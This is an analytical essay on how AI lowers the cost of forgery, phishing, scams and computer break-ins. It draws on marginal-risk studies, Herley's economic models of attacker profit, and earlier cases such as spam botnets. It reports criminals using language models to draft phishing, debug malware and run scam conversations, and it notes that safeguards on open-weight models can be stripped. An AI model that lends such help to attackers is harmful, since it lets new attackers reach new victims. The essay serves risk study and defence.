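# When cheaper attacks change the kind of harm: forgery, spam, fraud and cyberattacks

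## The claim that AI only automates what skilled people could already do

Forgery, spam, fraud and computer break-ins are older than artificial intelligence (AI), and so are the defences against them. AI mostly makes these attacks cheaper and easier to carry out. A person who never learned image editing can now make a convincing fake photograph, and a fraudster can write fluent messages in a language they do not speak. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much danger this adds. A common view is that it adds little, because AI only automates what skilled people could already do. The opposing view is that the need for skill kept many people out of crime.

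Many of the tools in this dispute use a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and produce computer code. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions, for example on the web, to reach a goal with little human oversight. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Whether a model is open-weight matters a good deal for crime. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once a developer has released the weights, nobody can recall them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and users can strip out the safeguards.

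The "only automates" argument goes roughly like this:

1. Skilled people could already forge a photograph, write a persuasive scam or break into a poorly defended network.
2. AI does the same things more cheaply.
3. So AI adds, at most, more of the same attacks.
4. Existing defences work no matter who or what produced the attack, so they will go on working.

Investigators who track attackers have found a fair amount of evidence for this claim. By October 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had shut down more than 40 networks of abusive accounts, and its investigators reported "no evidence of new tactics" in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One Russian-speaking developer was using the model to debug password-stealing software. A group of Chinese-language operators was using it to fix their tools and draft phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up information).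 In both cases, the attackers were using AI for work they already did. The telecoms company Verizon reached a similar view in 2026, according to News Times' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026), but added that this view might already be out of date.

But OpenAI could see only the accounts it caught, and the operators it described in most detail seem to have been in the business already. We learn little from them about people who would have stayed out without the help. The first step of the argument, which is about what skilled people "could" already do, leaves those people out. Skilled people could already break into networks, but that would be just as true if there were only fifty of them. Trying an attack once on one target takes money, time, and skill that the attacker had to learn first. Someone who studied for five years before their first break-in put a lot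 into it, even if the break-in itself took an afternoon.

### Marginal risk

The careful version of the argument compares AI with what was already available, rather than assuming that AI adds little. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already made possible. They called this the marginal risk. One of their examples is a language model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens. The same information is on the internet, so showing that the model can supply it is not enough to show added danger.

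The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps, which they apply to spear phishing, or phishing with a message tailored to one recipient. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without the model (people already write such messages by hand) and the defences that exist without it, such as spam filters. The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. The last two are to ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with AI of their own, and to set out the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues observed that filters in email services and operating systems work on a deceptive message whether a person or a model wrote it, which is about the best support there is for the idea that existing defences still apply.

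When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they judged six incomplete. They concluded that those studies, taken alone, did not show that open models had raised the risk, but they did not call the studies wrong. It is easy to mistake this lack of proof for evidence that the risk has not increased, especially because evidence about the risks of AI emerges slowly, as Bengio and colleagues note.

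Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. The first was the automated search for software vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker can use to get in. Attackers had long had free tools for this, but defenders could run the same tools first and fix what they found. The group knew of no malicious users who had succeeded in automating the search with open models, and they rated the marginal risk as low. They said this rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

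The second assumption has not held up well. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In this kind of hacking test, the entrant must break through security to find hidden data. A rating of "low" from February 2024 describes only the models of that time.

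Their other case was sexual images altered or fabricated without the subject's consent. Here, too, skilled people could already do it. Forgers had used Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women before the recent open models. Yet Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as "considerable", because users could adapt an open model to produce images of one particular person, people with no expertise could then use the adapted version, and the software ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, where no company could block it. The first two premises were true in this case and the conclusion was still false, so the framework does not always support the people who cite it against alarm.

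Kapoor and colleagues also accepted that volume alone might defeat a defence. For example, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police resources for dealing with them. They noted that the framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and does not cover threats that nobody has thought of.

The idea has since moved into policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers centre their calculations on marginal risk, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contains models of cyber and biological risk that separate the harm expected without AI from the harm AI adds. Bengio and colleagues accept the concept but caution about using it repeatedly, because small increases can compound. If each of ten releases raises some risk by 5 percent over the release before, each increase looks harmless, but the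 total increase is 63 percent.

### Scarce skill as a safeguard

The security writer Bruce Schneier made the opposing case in July 2026, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. For most of history, he argues, having the skill to do something and being able to do it were the same thing, until computers let people do things they lacked the skill for. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in half an hour. They may have been boasting, but they knew how networks worked. "Script kiddies" (a hackers' insult) understood very little and ran tools that others had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers rose. Schneier thinks AI is now widening the gap between skill and ability much faster, since models can carry out attacks with minimal prompting.

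Schneier adds that doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to bring down bridges, but murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He thinks this is because their long training also teaches a moral code, which people miss if they get the ability without the training.

This second claim is weaker than the first. Most people with no medical training do not want to poison anyone either, so the rarity of murderous doctors may show only that murderers are rare. The effect of AI depends on how many people want to commit a crime but don't know how. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says of biological weapons that unskilled people stand to gain the most from AI. The number of people held back from mass murder by lack of skill is presumably small, but the number held back from fraud is probably much larger, because wanting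 money is ordinary. Schneier gives no counts for either group, though the argument depends heavily on them.

He also expects the safeguards that AI companies build into their models to fail in the long run, because he thinks smaller open models without safeguards are just as good as the leading ones. This overstates how good they are, since Bengio and colleagues put the best open models somewhat less than a year behind the best closed ones. But a lag of that length only delays when people whom no company can monitor gain an ability.

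Eight years earlier, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and 24 co-authors, including Amodei, predicted what would happen if skill stopped being scarce. AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, increase the rate of attacks, and widen the set of plausible targets. They based this on cost, calling a system efficient if, once trained, it can do a task faster or more cheaply than a human, and scalable if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times. As efficient systems spread, more people can afford an attack. If the systems are also scalable, existing attackers can strike far more often. Together, these changes can make it worthwhile to attack people whom attackers would previously have ignored.

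Their main example was spear phishing, which takes skilled labour to do well. The attacker has to pick a valuable target, study that person's contacts, and write something those contacts might plausibly send. Attackers therefore had to choose between sending a few good messages and many bad ones. If software does the research and the writing, that trade-off becomes less severe, and attackers can be less selective about their targets and don't need to share a language with them.

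Brundage and colleagues thought AI might also make people more willing to attack, since it lets them stay anonymous and keeps them at a distance from their victims. They also denied that AI would only automate what skilled people could already do. Hardly anyone can imitate a stranger's voice well enough to pass for a recording, but they expected speech software to do so. In Axios' *When bad AI happens to good people* (2018), Jack Clark, a co-author, said that nuclear weapons take serious expertise to build and use, while off-the-shelf AI would not.

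These predictions came from a workshop and the research that followed it, not from measurements. They covered roughly the next five years and applied only if adequate defences did not appear. They are useful mainly because they are specific enough to check.

### Degree and kind

The two sides are easier to compare if we separate changes in degree from changes in kind. Cheaper attacks change harm in degree when the same attackers harm the same sorts of victim in the same way, only more often or at more profit. The Russian-speaking malware developer identified by OpenAI, who used a chatbot to debug his code faster, appears to be an example. Cheaper attacks change harm in kind when they bring in new attackers, make new victims worth attacking, or push the number of attempts past what a defence can process. A teenager who could never have used Photoshop to fake a nude picture of a classmate,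 but can now do it on a phone, is a new attacker, and the classmate may well be a new victim.

The three signs to look for in the evidence are new attackers, new victims, and volume that stops a defence working. These nearly match the 2018 predictions, except that Brundage and colleagues counted any rise in the rate of attack as an expansion of the threat. A rise that a spam filter absorbs unnoticed is a change in degree, however large, and it becomes a change in kind when the filter, the police unit or the volunteer who reads the reports cannot keep up.

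It would be useful to have a number for how far the price of an attack must fall before we can assume that the kind of harm has changed. Lawyers have tried to find one.

### A tenfold rule for surveillance

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had fixed a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Five of the nine justices thought that tracking of this length intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though the device did little more than automate what police could already do. Officers had always been free to follow a car, and under the Court's earlier decisions people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Schneier's point about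 skill also applies to labour here, because following someone for a month took so many officers that police hardly ever did it.

Alito did not say how large a fall in cost should count. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, tried to supply figures. They priced an FBI agent at $50 an hour, added running costs such as petrol and service fees, and compared ways of covertly following one car around the clock. One was the beeper, a radio transmitter that agents attach to the car and follow from a vehicle a few miles behind.

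| Method | Cost per hour | Total for one day | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, five agents | $275 | $6,600 | $184,800 |
| One car, two agents, a beeper | $105 to $113 | $2,720 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 to $10 | $240 | $240 |

Over 28 days, the five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device (the essay's text has "nearly 775"), and the beeper cost about 295 times as much. The five cars cost only about 2.6 times as much as the beeper. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the older one did. The rule fits the Court's decisions, which had allowed beepers on public roads but objected to a month of GPS tracking.

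They conceded that the choice of ten was "somewhat arbitrary", and their own figures show that the result also depends heavily on how long the investigation lasts and which older method is used for comparison. The GPS device costs $240 whether it runs for a day or a month, because nearly all of the money pays agents to install and remove it. It becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper after about 21 hours of tracking, and ten times cheaper than using five cars after about nine. A series of smaller drops could also escape the rule. Two fivefold drops in a row make a 25-fold drop, but neither crosses the line unless somebody measures from before the first.

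The figures also leave out the price of equipment, which is reasonable for the FBI because police can spread it over many cases. Leaving out what it takes to get started would be a mistake in estimates for crime, because the money and, above all, the years of learning required kept newcomers out.

A different calculation in the same essay is more persuasive than the ratio. At the time of the ruling the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following that many people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, and the bureau had only 13,785 in total. This shows a change in kind without the need to choose a multiple, because the old method had a bottleneck (a step that limits how much anyone can do, whatever the other steps cost) and the new method removed it. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) sets prices aside and proposes a direct cap on the number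 of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period.

Any fixed multiple would be even harder to defend for crime than for policing. A tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt may attract no new attackers if an attempt still costs more than it is expected to earn, while a 10% fall can attract many if it brings the cost below the expected gain.

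## Economic models of who attacks, and whom, when attacks get cheaper

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, spent years working out whom attackers choose when an attempt has to earn more than it costs. He wanted to explain why most of the internet's roughly two billion users at the time came to no harm, even though most ignored basic security advice.

### The profit condition

Security engineers often picture one attacker facing one victim and trying everything until something works. The victim then has to block every possible attack. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, pointed out that this cannot be the situation of two billion people, because there are nowhere near two billion attackers. Even two million attackers would have a thousand users each. So attackers have to choose, and the ones who want money need to meet a condition:

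E(G) − C > 0

G is the gain from an attack, E(G) is the average gain, and C is the cost of an attack.

The average includes failures. A scam that takes $1,000 from one person in 500 earns $2 per attempt, so it loses money if an attempt costs $3. C includes the cost of every step, from finding people who might pay to turning access into cash. Turning access into cash is hard because a bank can reverse most transfers once it discovers a fraud. Thieves therefore rely on "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible one, often without knowing that they are helping a fraud. Each mule is useful for only one or two transfers before they start to bounce. Herley concluded that recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, limited the password-stealing business, and he thought this explained reports that stolen logins sold for fractions of a penny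 on the dollar.

Herley argues that online attacks must cost something, because if they were free, criminals would attack everybody all the time and there would be far more spam than there is. An attempt breaks even when its expected gain equals its cost, and most of what follows is about who and what falls on either side of that point.

### Why most people escape targeted attacks

In a scalable attack, the cost barely depends on how many people are attacked. Doubling the recipients of a bulk email, for example, adds almost nothing to the cost. Herley writes this as C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. In a targeted attack, such as spear phishing or guessing a password from the name of somebody's dog, the criminal has to put in effort for each victim, so the cost grows in proportion to N. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley told a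 2010 workshop that for scalable attacks, "you attack everyone as often as possible".

A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people than a bulk attacker, so she has to succeed more often or take more from each victim. Herley calculates in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that if the bulk attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, the targeted attacker does equally well only if her success rate multiplied by her takings per victim is 10,000 times higher. For example, she could succeed 100 times as often and take 100 times as much each time. This gives her a reason to choose people who are visibly rich. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few enormous fortunes pull the average up, and attacking anyone else lowers her average takings.

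Florêncio and Herley illustrated the argument with an everyday example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. So most people are safe from targeted attacks, however bad their passwords are, but only while such attacks cost more than they bring in.

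### Finding the people worth attacking

Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, meaning that they would fall for the attack and the criminal could get the money out. Herley calls this share d. The attacker can't see who these people are, so he chooses targets by outward signs such as job and address. Suppose also that his costs mean he needs one success in every 20 attempts, a share Herley calls T. If he chose at random, he would succeed once in 10,000 attempts, so the signs have to raise his success rate by a factor of T/d, which is 500. To do that, they must be about 500 times more common among good targets than among everybody else.

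A million people would include 100 good targets. If half of those show the sign, the attacker can find 50 victims, and if he needs one success in every 20 attempts, he can make at most 1,000 attempts. So no more than 950 of the other 999,900 people, or about one in a thousand, may show the sign, and few signs produce so few false positives.

If each attempt becomes 50 times cheaper, one success in 1,000 is enough, and the factor falls from 500 to 10. The attacker can afford 50,000 attempts to find the same 50 victims, and can use a sign that one in twenty of the wrong people also show.

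Herley compares the attacker's task to medical testing. Mammograms flag about 94% of the cases they should and 6.5% of those they shouldn't, a ratio of about 14.5. For decisions to remove an appendix, the ratio is about 7.8. Doctors reached these ratios with decades of practice and millions of cases to learn from. An attacker who needs a ratio of 500 needs a test dozens of times better than a mammogram, while one who needs 10 could use a slightly worse one. The attacker also has to find victims before he can learn what they look like, which is very difficult when they are rare. Cheaper attempts help with this too, because he can make more mistakes while learning.

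Herley's related paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out how many good targets an attacker should pursue to make the most profit. He should start with the most promising people and work down the list until the next batch costs as much as it brings in. Take the same million people, and suppose that a success nets 100 times what a failure costs and that the attacker can tell a good target from a bad one 90% of the time. His most profitable plan is to attack about 5 of the 100 good targets and about 290 other people, leaving alone the other 95 good targets, who would also have paid.

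If a failed attack then costs a tenth as much, the attacker's best plan under the same formula is to attack about 36 good targets and nearly 15,000 other people. Victims increase sevenfold and wasted attempts about fiftyfold. Most of the added attempts reach people who will never pay anything but have to delete, filter or report them.

### When answering replies costs almost nothing

In the scam named in the title of Herley's paper, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for a fee to release it. Of the emails catalogued on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned another West African country. This is odd, because by then "Nigeria" was practically a synonym for "scam".

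Herley argued that sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but answering a reply takes hours. A plausible email would draw more replies and more people who eventually paid, but it would also draw many who corresponded for a while and then backed out when asked for money. With an absurd story, the scammer loses some victims but spends no time on people who would have backed out.

Herley deduced this from his model and did not test it by comparing the profits of different letters, so scammers may have had more ordinary reasons, such as copying each other. But his underlying point about labour is a good one. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Phishing* applies it to language models, on the grounds that the slow work of persuading people always held scams back, rather than the number of people who replied to the first email.

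Holding the conversations that a scam requires is now very cheap. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had language models play both seller and buyer in a common marketplace scam, where the seller offers free furniture and asks for $70 in advance for delivery. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, so one $70 payment would cover more than 4,600 of them. These figures leave out the cost of the marketplace accounts, the listings and the handling of the money, and the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture. The study's cost per conversation is therefore a better guide to real fraud than any cost per payment.

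When a wasted conversation costs a cent or two, the scammer no longer needs to put off sceptics, so he can write a believable letter and answer everybody. Manish Goregaokar drew this conclusion in Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, and said that people who felt too clever for the Nigerian prince scam could no longer safely assume that. They had seen through the crude version, but nobody had spent the money to try a good one on them. If he is right, the harm has changed in kind, because it now reaches people who were not victims before.

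Even if talking to targets is free, scammers can still have a reason to screen them, because some may be decoys. "Scambaiters" pose as victims to waste a scammer's time or learn which accounts he uses, and programs can now do this too. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, modelled a contest in which both the scammer and the decoy are automated. The scammer builds trust, introduces a story and asks for money, and he reveals the account to pay into only at the end. If he reveals it to a decoy, the defenders report it and he loses the account. In the simulations, his profit turned negative once decoys made up a large enough share of the targets he talked to.

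Herley suggested decoys in 2012, mainly as a way to use up scammers' time. That loses most of its effect when scammers can reply cheaply, but cheap replies don't make up for losing a bank account. Satyam and colleagues also found that defenders gained the advantage when both sides improved at the same pace, though this result depends on the starting values they chose.

### Little-used software and ordinary people

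Herley's condition covers crime in general. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, wrote a version of it for computer break-ins. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to get in, and they put the value of an attack as follows:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

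A program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier, so attackers go for popular software. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if finding and exploiting a flaw costs even $1,000, an attacker needs several thousand potential victims to expect a profit. At $100, several hundred would be enough. Security researchers also tend to ignore small programs, since checking them brings little money or recognition, so these programs probably contain many simple flaws that nobody has ever looked for.

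Carlini and colleagues also expect the profit per victim to rise. Break-ins involve the same choice that Brundage and colleagues saw in phishing, between a few good attempts and many bad ones. Ransomware is typical of the crude kind. It locks up every victim's files until they pay, which works because nearly everyone wants their files back. Software that could read a person's emails and look through their photographs might find something they would pay much more to keep private. Criminals would then give ordinary people the individual attention they used to reserve for executives.

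In one example, Herley divides a group of vulnerable people into 20 smaller groups, each of which needs a different attack. The number of victims falls by a factor of 17, though just as many people are vulnerable. Variety in computers, programs and habits therefore protects people. A program that can adapt to each machine it attacks would in effect turn the 20 groups back into one.

The value equation leaves out the chance that a failed attempt alerts the victim and spoils other attempts. Carlini and colleagues say that a model's mistakes hardly matter, because an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value, which is fair if the failures go unnoticed. They also assume that the attacker is already a capable criminal group, so their prediction covers new victims but not new attackers. When they made that prediction, several of the attacks they tested still cost more than they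 were likely to earn.

Attackers may have since begun to behave this way. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Conor Sherman, chief information security officer of the security company Sysdig, says attackers now go after targets they might once have passed over. But this is one executive's impression, and his company sells protection against such attacks.

### Bottlenecks

These models all assign an attack a single price, but an attack has several steps, and usually only some of them get cheaper. In a hypothetical scam, each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a $1,000 payment, and moving the money through mules costs $300 per success. A success nets $700, so a conversation is worth 70 cents on average.

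Suppose a scam brings in 70 cents per conversation. If each conversation takes $5 worth of somebody's time, the scammer loses $4.30 on each one and has no reason to run the scam. If software holds the conversation for 10 cents, the scammer makes 60 cents. Once the cost per conversation falls below 70 cents, people start committing a crime that was previously unprofitable.

Next, suppose his mules can move only 20 payments a week. About 20,000 conversations produce 20 payments, and any more would bring in money he can't collect.

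| Price of a conversation | Conversations per week | Victims per week | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| $0.50 | 20,000 | 20 | $4,000 |
| $0.10 | 20,000 | 20 | $12,000 |
| $0.01 | 20,000 | 20 | $13,800 |

When the cost of a conversation falls tenfold, from $5 to 50 cents, the scam goes from no victims to 20 a week. A further fiftyfold fall, to one cent, more than triples the profit but adds no victims. Once the scam breaks even, the number of mules limits the number of victims, so cheaper conversations only increase the criminal's profit.

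The scammer might still use cheap conversations to do more harm. The mules limit the number of payments but not their size, so he could hold 100,000 conversations, find 100 people willing to pay, and collect only from the 20 who would pay most. He may not keep the extra profit, though. When a conversation costs a cent, he can pay mules almost $990 per success and still come out ahead, so scammers who compete for the same mules will bid up the fee. In the published version of his article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley guessed that much of the value in cybercrime goes to those who sell infrastructure to other criminals, and this bidding could be how that happens.

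This bottleneck may be weaker than Herley's account suggests, because that account relied on banks reversing transfers. Many scammers now persuade victims to send the money themselves, often by a fast payment service or in cryptocurrency, which is harder to reverse. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed such victims only 12% of the time in 2023. Scammers still need accounts to receive the money, but they also recruit mules through conversation, with fake job offers and fake romances. If software lowers the cost of persuasion, it may also lower the cost of recruiting mules, and the limit of 20 payments would rise.

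For break-ins, the bottleneck can be turning a suspected flaw into a working attack. A model can read unfamiliar code and list many suspected flaws for very little money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) distinguishes these from flaws with a credible path to an attack, and warns against assuming that a reliable exploit will cost no more than the computing time used to look for it. As long as someone still has to confirm the flaws and build the exploits, a hundred times as many suspected flaws won't lead to a hundred times as many break-ins.

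### Who enters

The discussion so far has assumed a scammer with no competitors. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) examines what happens to phishing when anyone can join in. It borrows a model from the economics of fishing, in which nobody can keep others out of the sea, so boats keep arriving until fishing earns no more than other work.

In the model, phishers put in a total of E hours and steal a total of H(E). Each hour costs a phisher an amount a, which is mostly what he could have earned doing something else. People keep joining until the average takings per hour, H(E)/E, fall to a. At that point, phishers as a group steal exactly as much as their effort costs them, and the average phisher earns no more than he would in another job.

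Herley and Florêncio then concluded that the easier phishing gets, the less phishers steal in total. In an invented example, phishers take $100 an hour when there are hardly any of them, and every extra thousand hours of phishing lowers the hourly takings by $1, because the easy victims have already lost their money or become more careful. If phishers could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, they will keep joining until they are putting in 60,000 hours and stealing $2.4 million. If a better tool cuts the cost of an hour's work to $20, they will put in 80,000 hours, a third more, and steal $1.6 million, a third less.

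But the result depends on the starting cost. Phishers in this example steal the most at 50,000 hours. If their cost fell from $80 an hour to $60, the hours would rise from 20,000 to 40,000, and the amount stolen would rise from $1.6 million to $2.4 million. Herley and Florêncio thought that real phishing was already past the peak. They pointed to growing volumes of phishing, but volume grows as costs fall on either side of the peak. They also cited a 2007 statement from PayPal's security chief that phishing was not among the company's top five loss threats, but that is one company's experience.

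Their model also keeps the number of potential victims fixed. An AI tool that writes well in Hungarian, or that fools people who see through ordinary phishing, adds potential victims, so the total could rise even if there are already too many phishers. In either case, cheaper phishing brings in more phishers and more attempts, and defenders have to deal with every attempt, whether or not anybody makes money from it.

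Newcomers can be slow to enter a profitable trade, and too many can enter. Herley and Florêncio mention the English privateers who raided Spanish and French ships from 1625. The privateers earned unusually good money for a while, partly because others underestimated how much bullion the Spanish ships carried, but within four years competition from newcomers had removed the excess profit. People may also carry on at a loss if they are gambling on a lucky break or have heard exaggerated stories of easy money. Some people who try AI-assisted crime will presumably lose money this way, which won't reduce the harm to their victims.

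The model treats all phishers as having the same alternatives, but people differ. A more realistic rule is that someone takes up a crime if

takings − cost of attempts − cost of learning − honest earnings given up − fear of punishment > 0

where the person puts their own value on each item, including how much they dread being caught. AI lowers the cost of attempts and the cost of learning. It does little to the other two. A good programmer could already have learned to break into computers quite cheaply, and stays out because of a comfortable salary and the thought of prison. For this person, AI changes very little. It changes much more for someone with poor job prospects who would have needed two years of study. Herley and Florêncio noticed the same thing about phishing: the return ends up depending on what else is open to the least skilled people who are able to do it.

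The effect of a price fall therefore depends on how many people were close to attacking at the old price. Imagine a city where ten people would try a certain scam if getting started took $5,000 worth of money and study. The same ten would try it at $500, but 300 would at $50. The first tenfold fall adds nobody and the second adds 290. Real figures like these are very hard to get, since people who stay out of crime leave no record of what would have drawn them in.

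Cheaper attacks also open the crime to people who couldn't otherwise afford a run of bad luck. Herley calculated that if an attack costs $20 and works once in 1,000 times, a criminal who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before his first victim, even if the attack is profitable on average. At 10 cents per attack, someone with $300 can make 3,000 attempts and has about a 95% chance of finding at least one victim.

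Herley assumed that the risk of arrest for internet crime was negligible. If would-be criminals think so too, fear of arrest deters few of them, and the main barriers must be skill, effort and conscience. AI reduces the skill and effort needed.

### Attackers who do not want money

All of these models deal with attacks made for profit. Carlini and colleagues set other motives aside, though they mention that hackers in 1996 changed the US Justice Department's website to read "Department of Injustice". Herley left open which people are most at risk from attackers who want something other than money.

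People whose attackers want something other than money can take little comfort from the profit models. Most of us escape targeted crime because the criminal can't tell who is worth attacking and would struggle to turn what he steals into cash. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner has neither problem, because he has already picked his victim and gets what he wants as soon as the picture is out or the account is gone. Herley describes the attack on Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, in which the attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan thought he was lucky that they hadn't gone after his bank account. Herley thought they would have been disappointed if they had tried to make money from what they had, and he may well be right, but Honan still lost his data.

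Attackers like these don't need revenue, so they go ahead if the satisfaction is worth the hours. When forging a nude photograph took weeks of practice, a teenager had to stay angry for weeks to do it, but if it takes five minutes, brief anger is enough. The limits on profit-seekers don't apply either. A shortage of money mules can't hold these attackers back. One bully's success also doesn't use up another's victims, so overcrowding won't push their numbers back down as it does in phishing.

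On the other hand, somebody with a grudge usually has only one or two targets, so the harm depends on how many people hold such grudges and lacked only the means to attack. Punishment may also work better against these attackers than against fraudsters, because the victim can often guess who did it and the culprit probably lives in the same town and under the same law.

### What dampens a price fall

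Doubling the number of attempts doesn't usually double an attacker's results. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which draws on a panel of experts, gives several reasons, including the bottlenecks already described. The cost moves to whatever step AI has not made cheaper, and automating a step that was already easy achieves little.

Another is diminishing returns. Someone trying to break into a company by spear phishing starts with the employees who are easy to identify and post a lot about themselves. With more time, he can write to other people, but they will be harder to find and fool. Criminals who look for badly protected devices also run out of them. One panellist described how ransomware gangs all seize on a cheap new exploit, attack every vulnerable organisation they can find within a couple of weeks, and then go quiet until the next one.

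More attempts also give defenders more chances to detect an attack. If one employee reports a suspicious email, the company's administrator can block the rest. The attacker can get around this by writing to more companies instead of more people at each one, but only if the companies don't share what they learn, and a mail provider with many customers sees the emails sent to all of them. The risk of detection also makes attackers sparing with zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, because using one widely gives defenders a chance to notice and fix it. Attackers would have much less reason to save a zero-day if they could find another the next week.

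Fear of retaliation can also deter attackers. One ransomware gang apologised after a partner attacked a children's hospital, presumably because it did not want that much police attention. States hold back for similar reasons, since they are vulnerable themselves. Golden Gate Institute adds that this may not apply to the people whom AI newly equips, who may have less to lose or may not think about the consequences. Retaliation therefore does more to limit a change in degree, such as an established gang doubling its attacks, than a change in kind, such as attacks by newcomers.

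Defenders also respond to a rise in attacks by training staff, tightening rules and fixing software, and they can use many of the attackers' tools to find flaws before a program goes on sale. But they move slowly, because a security update that breaks something can do as much damage as an attack. Golden Gate Institute gives the example of a shop whose new AI security system runs perfectly for ten months, then mistakes the Cyber Monday crowds for an attack and blocks millions of customers. Attackers can try things and discard what fails. The Institute therefore expects rapid change to favour attackers until things settle down. This is a judgement from experience, and the Institute doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

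Most of these limits restrict the number of attempts and do much less to stop more effective ones. If software made the scammer in the example ten times as persuasive, so that one conversation in 100 led to a payment, he would need only 2,000 conversations a week to keep his money mules busy. He would still have 20 victims a week, but only a tenth as many people who might report him.

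## Earlier price falls: spam, attacks for hire and home-printed banknotes

Some crimes have become much cheaper before. Email made it almost free to advertise to strangers, websites began selling subscriptions for attacks on other people's internet connections, and scanners and inkjet printers let people forge banknotes at home. The effects of these changes are hard to isolate because internet use was growing quickly over the same years. But researchers got closer to some of these criminals than they have to most people who misuse AI.

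### What a spam campaign earned

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, put the cost of direct mail at $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, or at least $250,000 per million. About 2% of recipients respond on average, so each response costs roughly $12 at the lower price. Spammers at the time charged a little under $80 to send a million emails, about 3,000 times less than the lower price for letters.

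Nobody knew how many people bought anything from spam, so Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely. Storm's operators sent instructions to the infected computers through intermediary machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. They changed the links in the spam that passed through so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. They took no money, and counted a sale whenever a visitor went on to the purchase page.

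In 26 days, the observed machines sent almost 350 million pharmacy emails, which led to 28 sales, or one per 12.5 million emails. All but one of the sales were for "male-enhancement" products. Together they would have brought in $2,731.88.

A spammer paying the going rate would have lost heavily, because sending that many emails would have cost more than $25,000 and the pharmacy would probably have kept about half of the takings. The campaign would have broken even only if sending had been 20 times cheaper. Since Storm kept sending, Kanich and colleagues inferred that the botnet's operators were probably also the advertisers, and that their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which implies that Storm's pharmacy spam took in about $7,000 a day, and would have taken in about $3.5 million a year if the campaign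 never paused.

They warned strongly against applying their rate to other spam. Twenty-eight is also small enough that chance could have made it 20 or 40.

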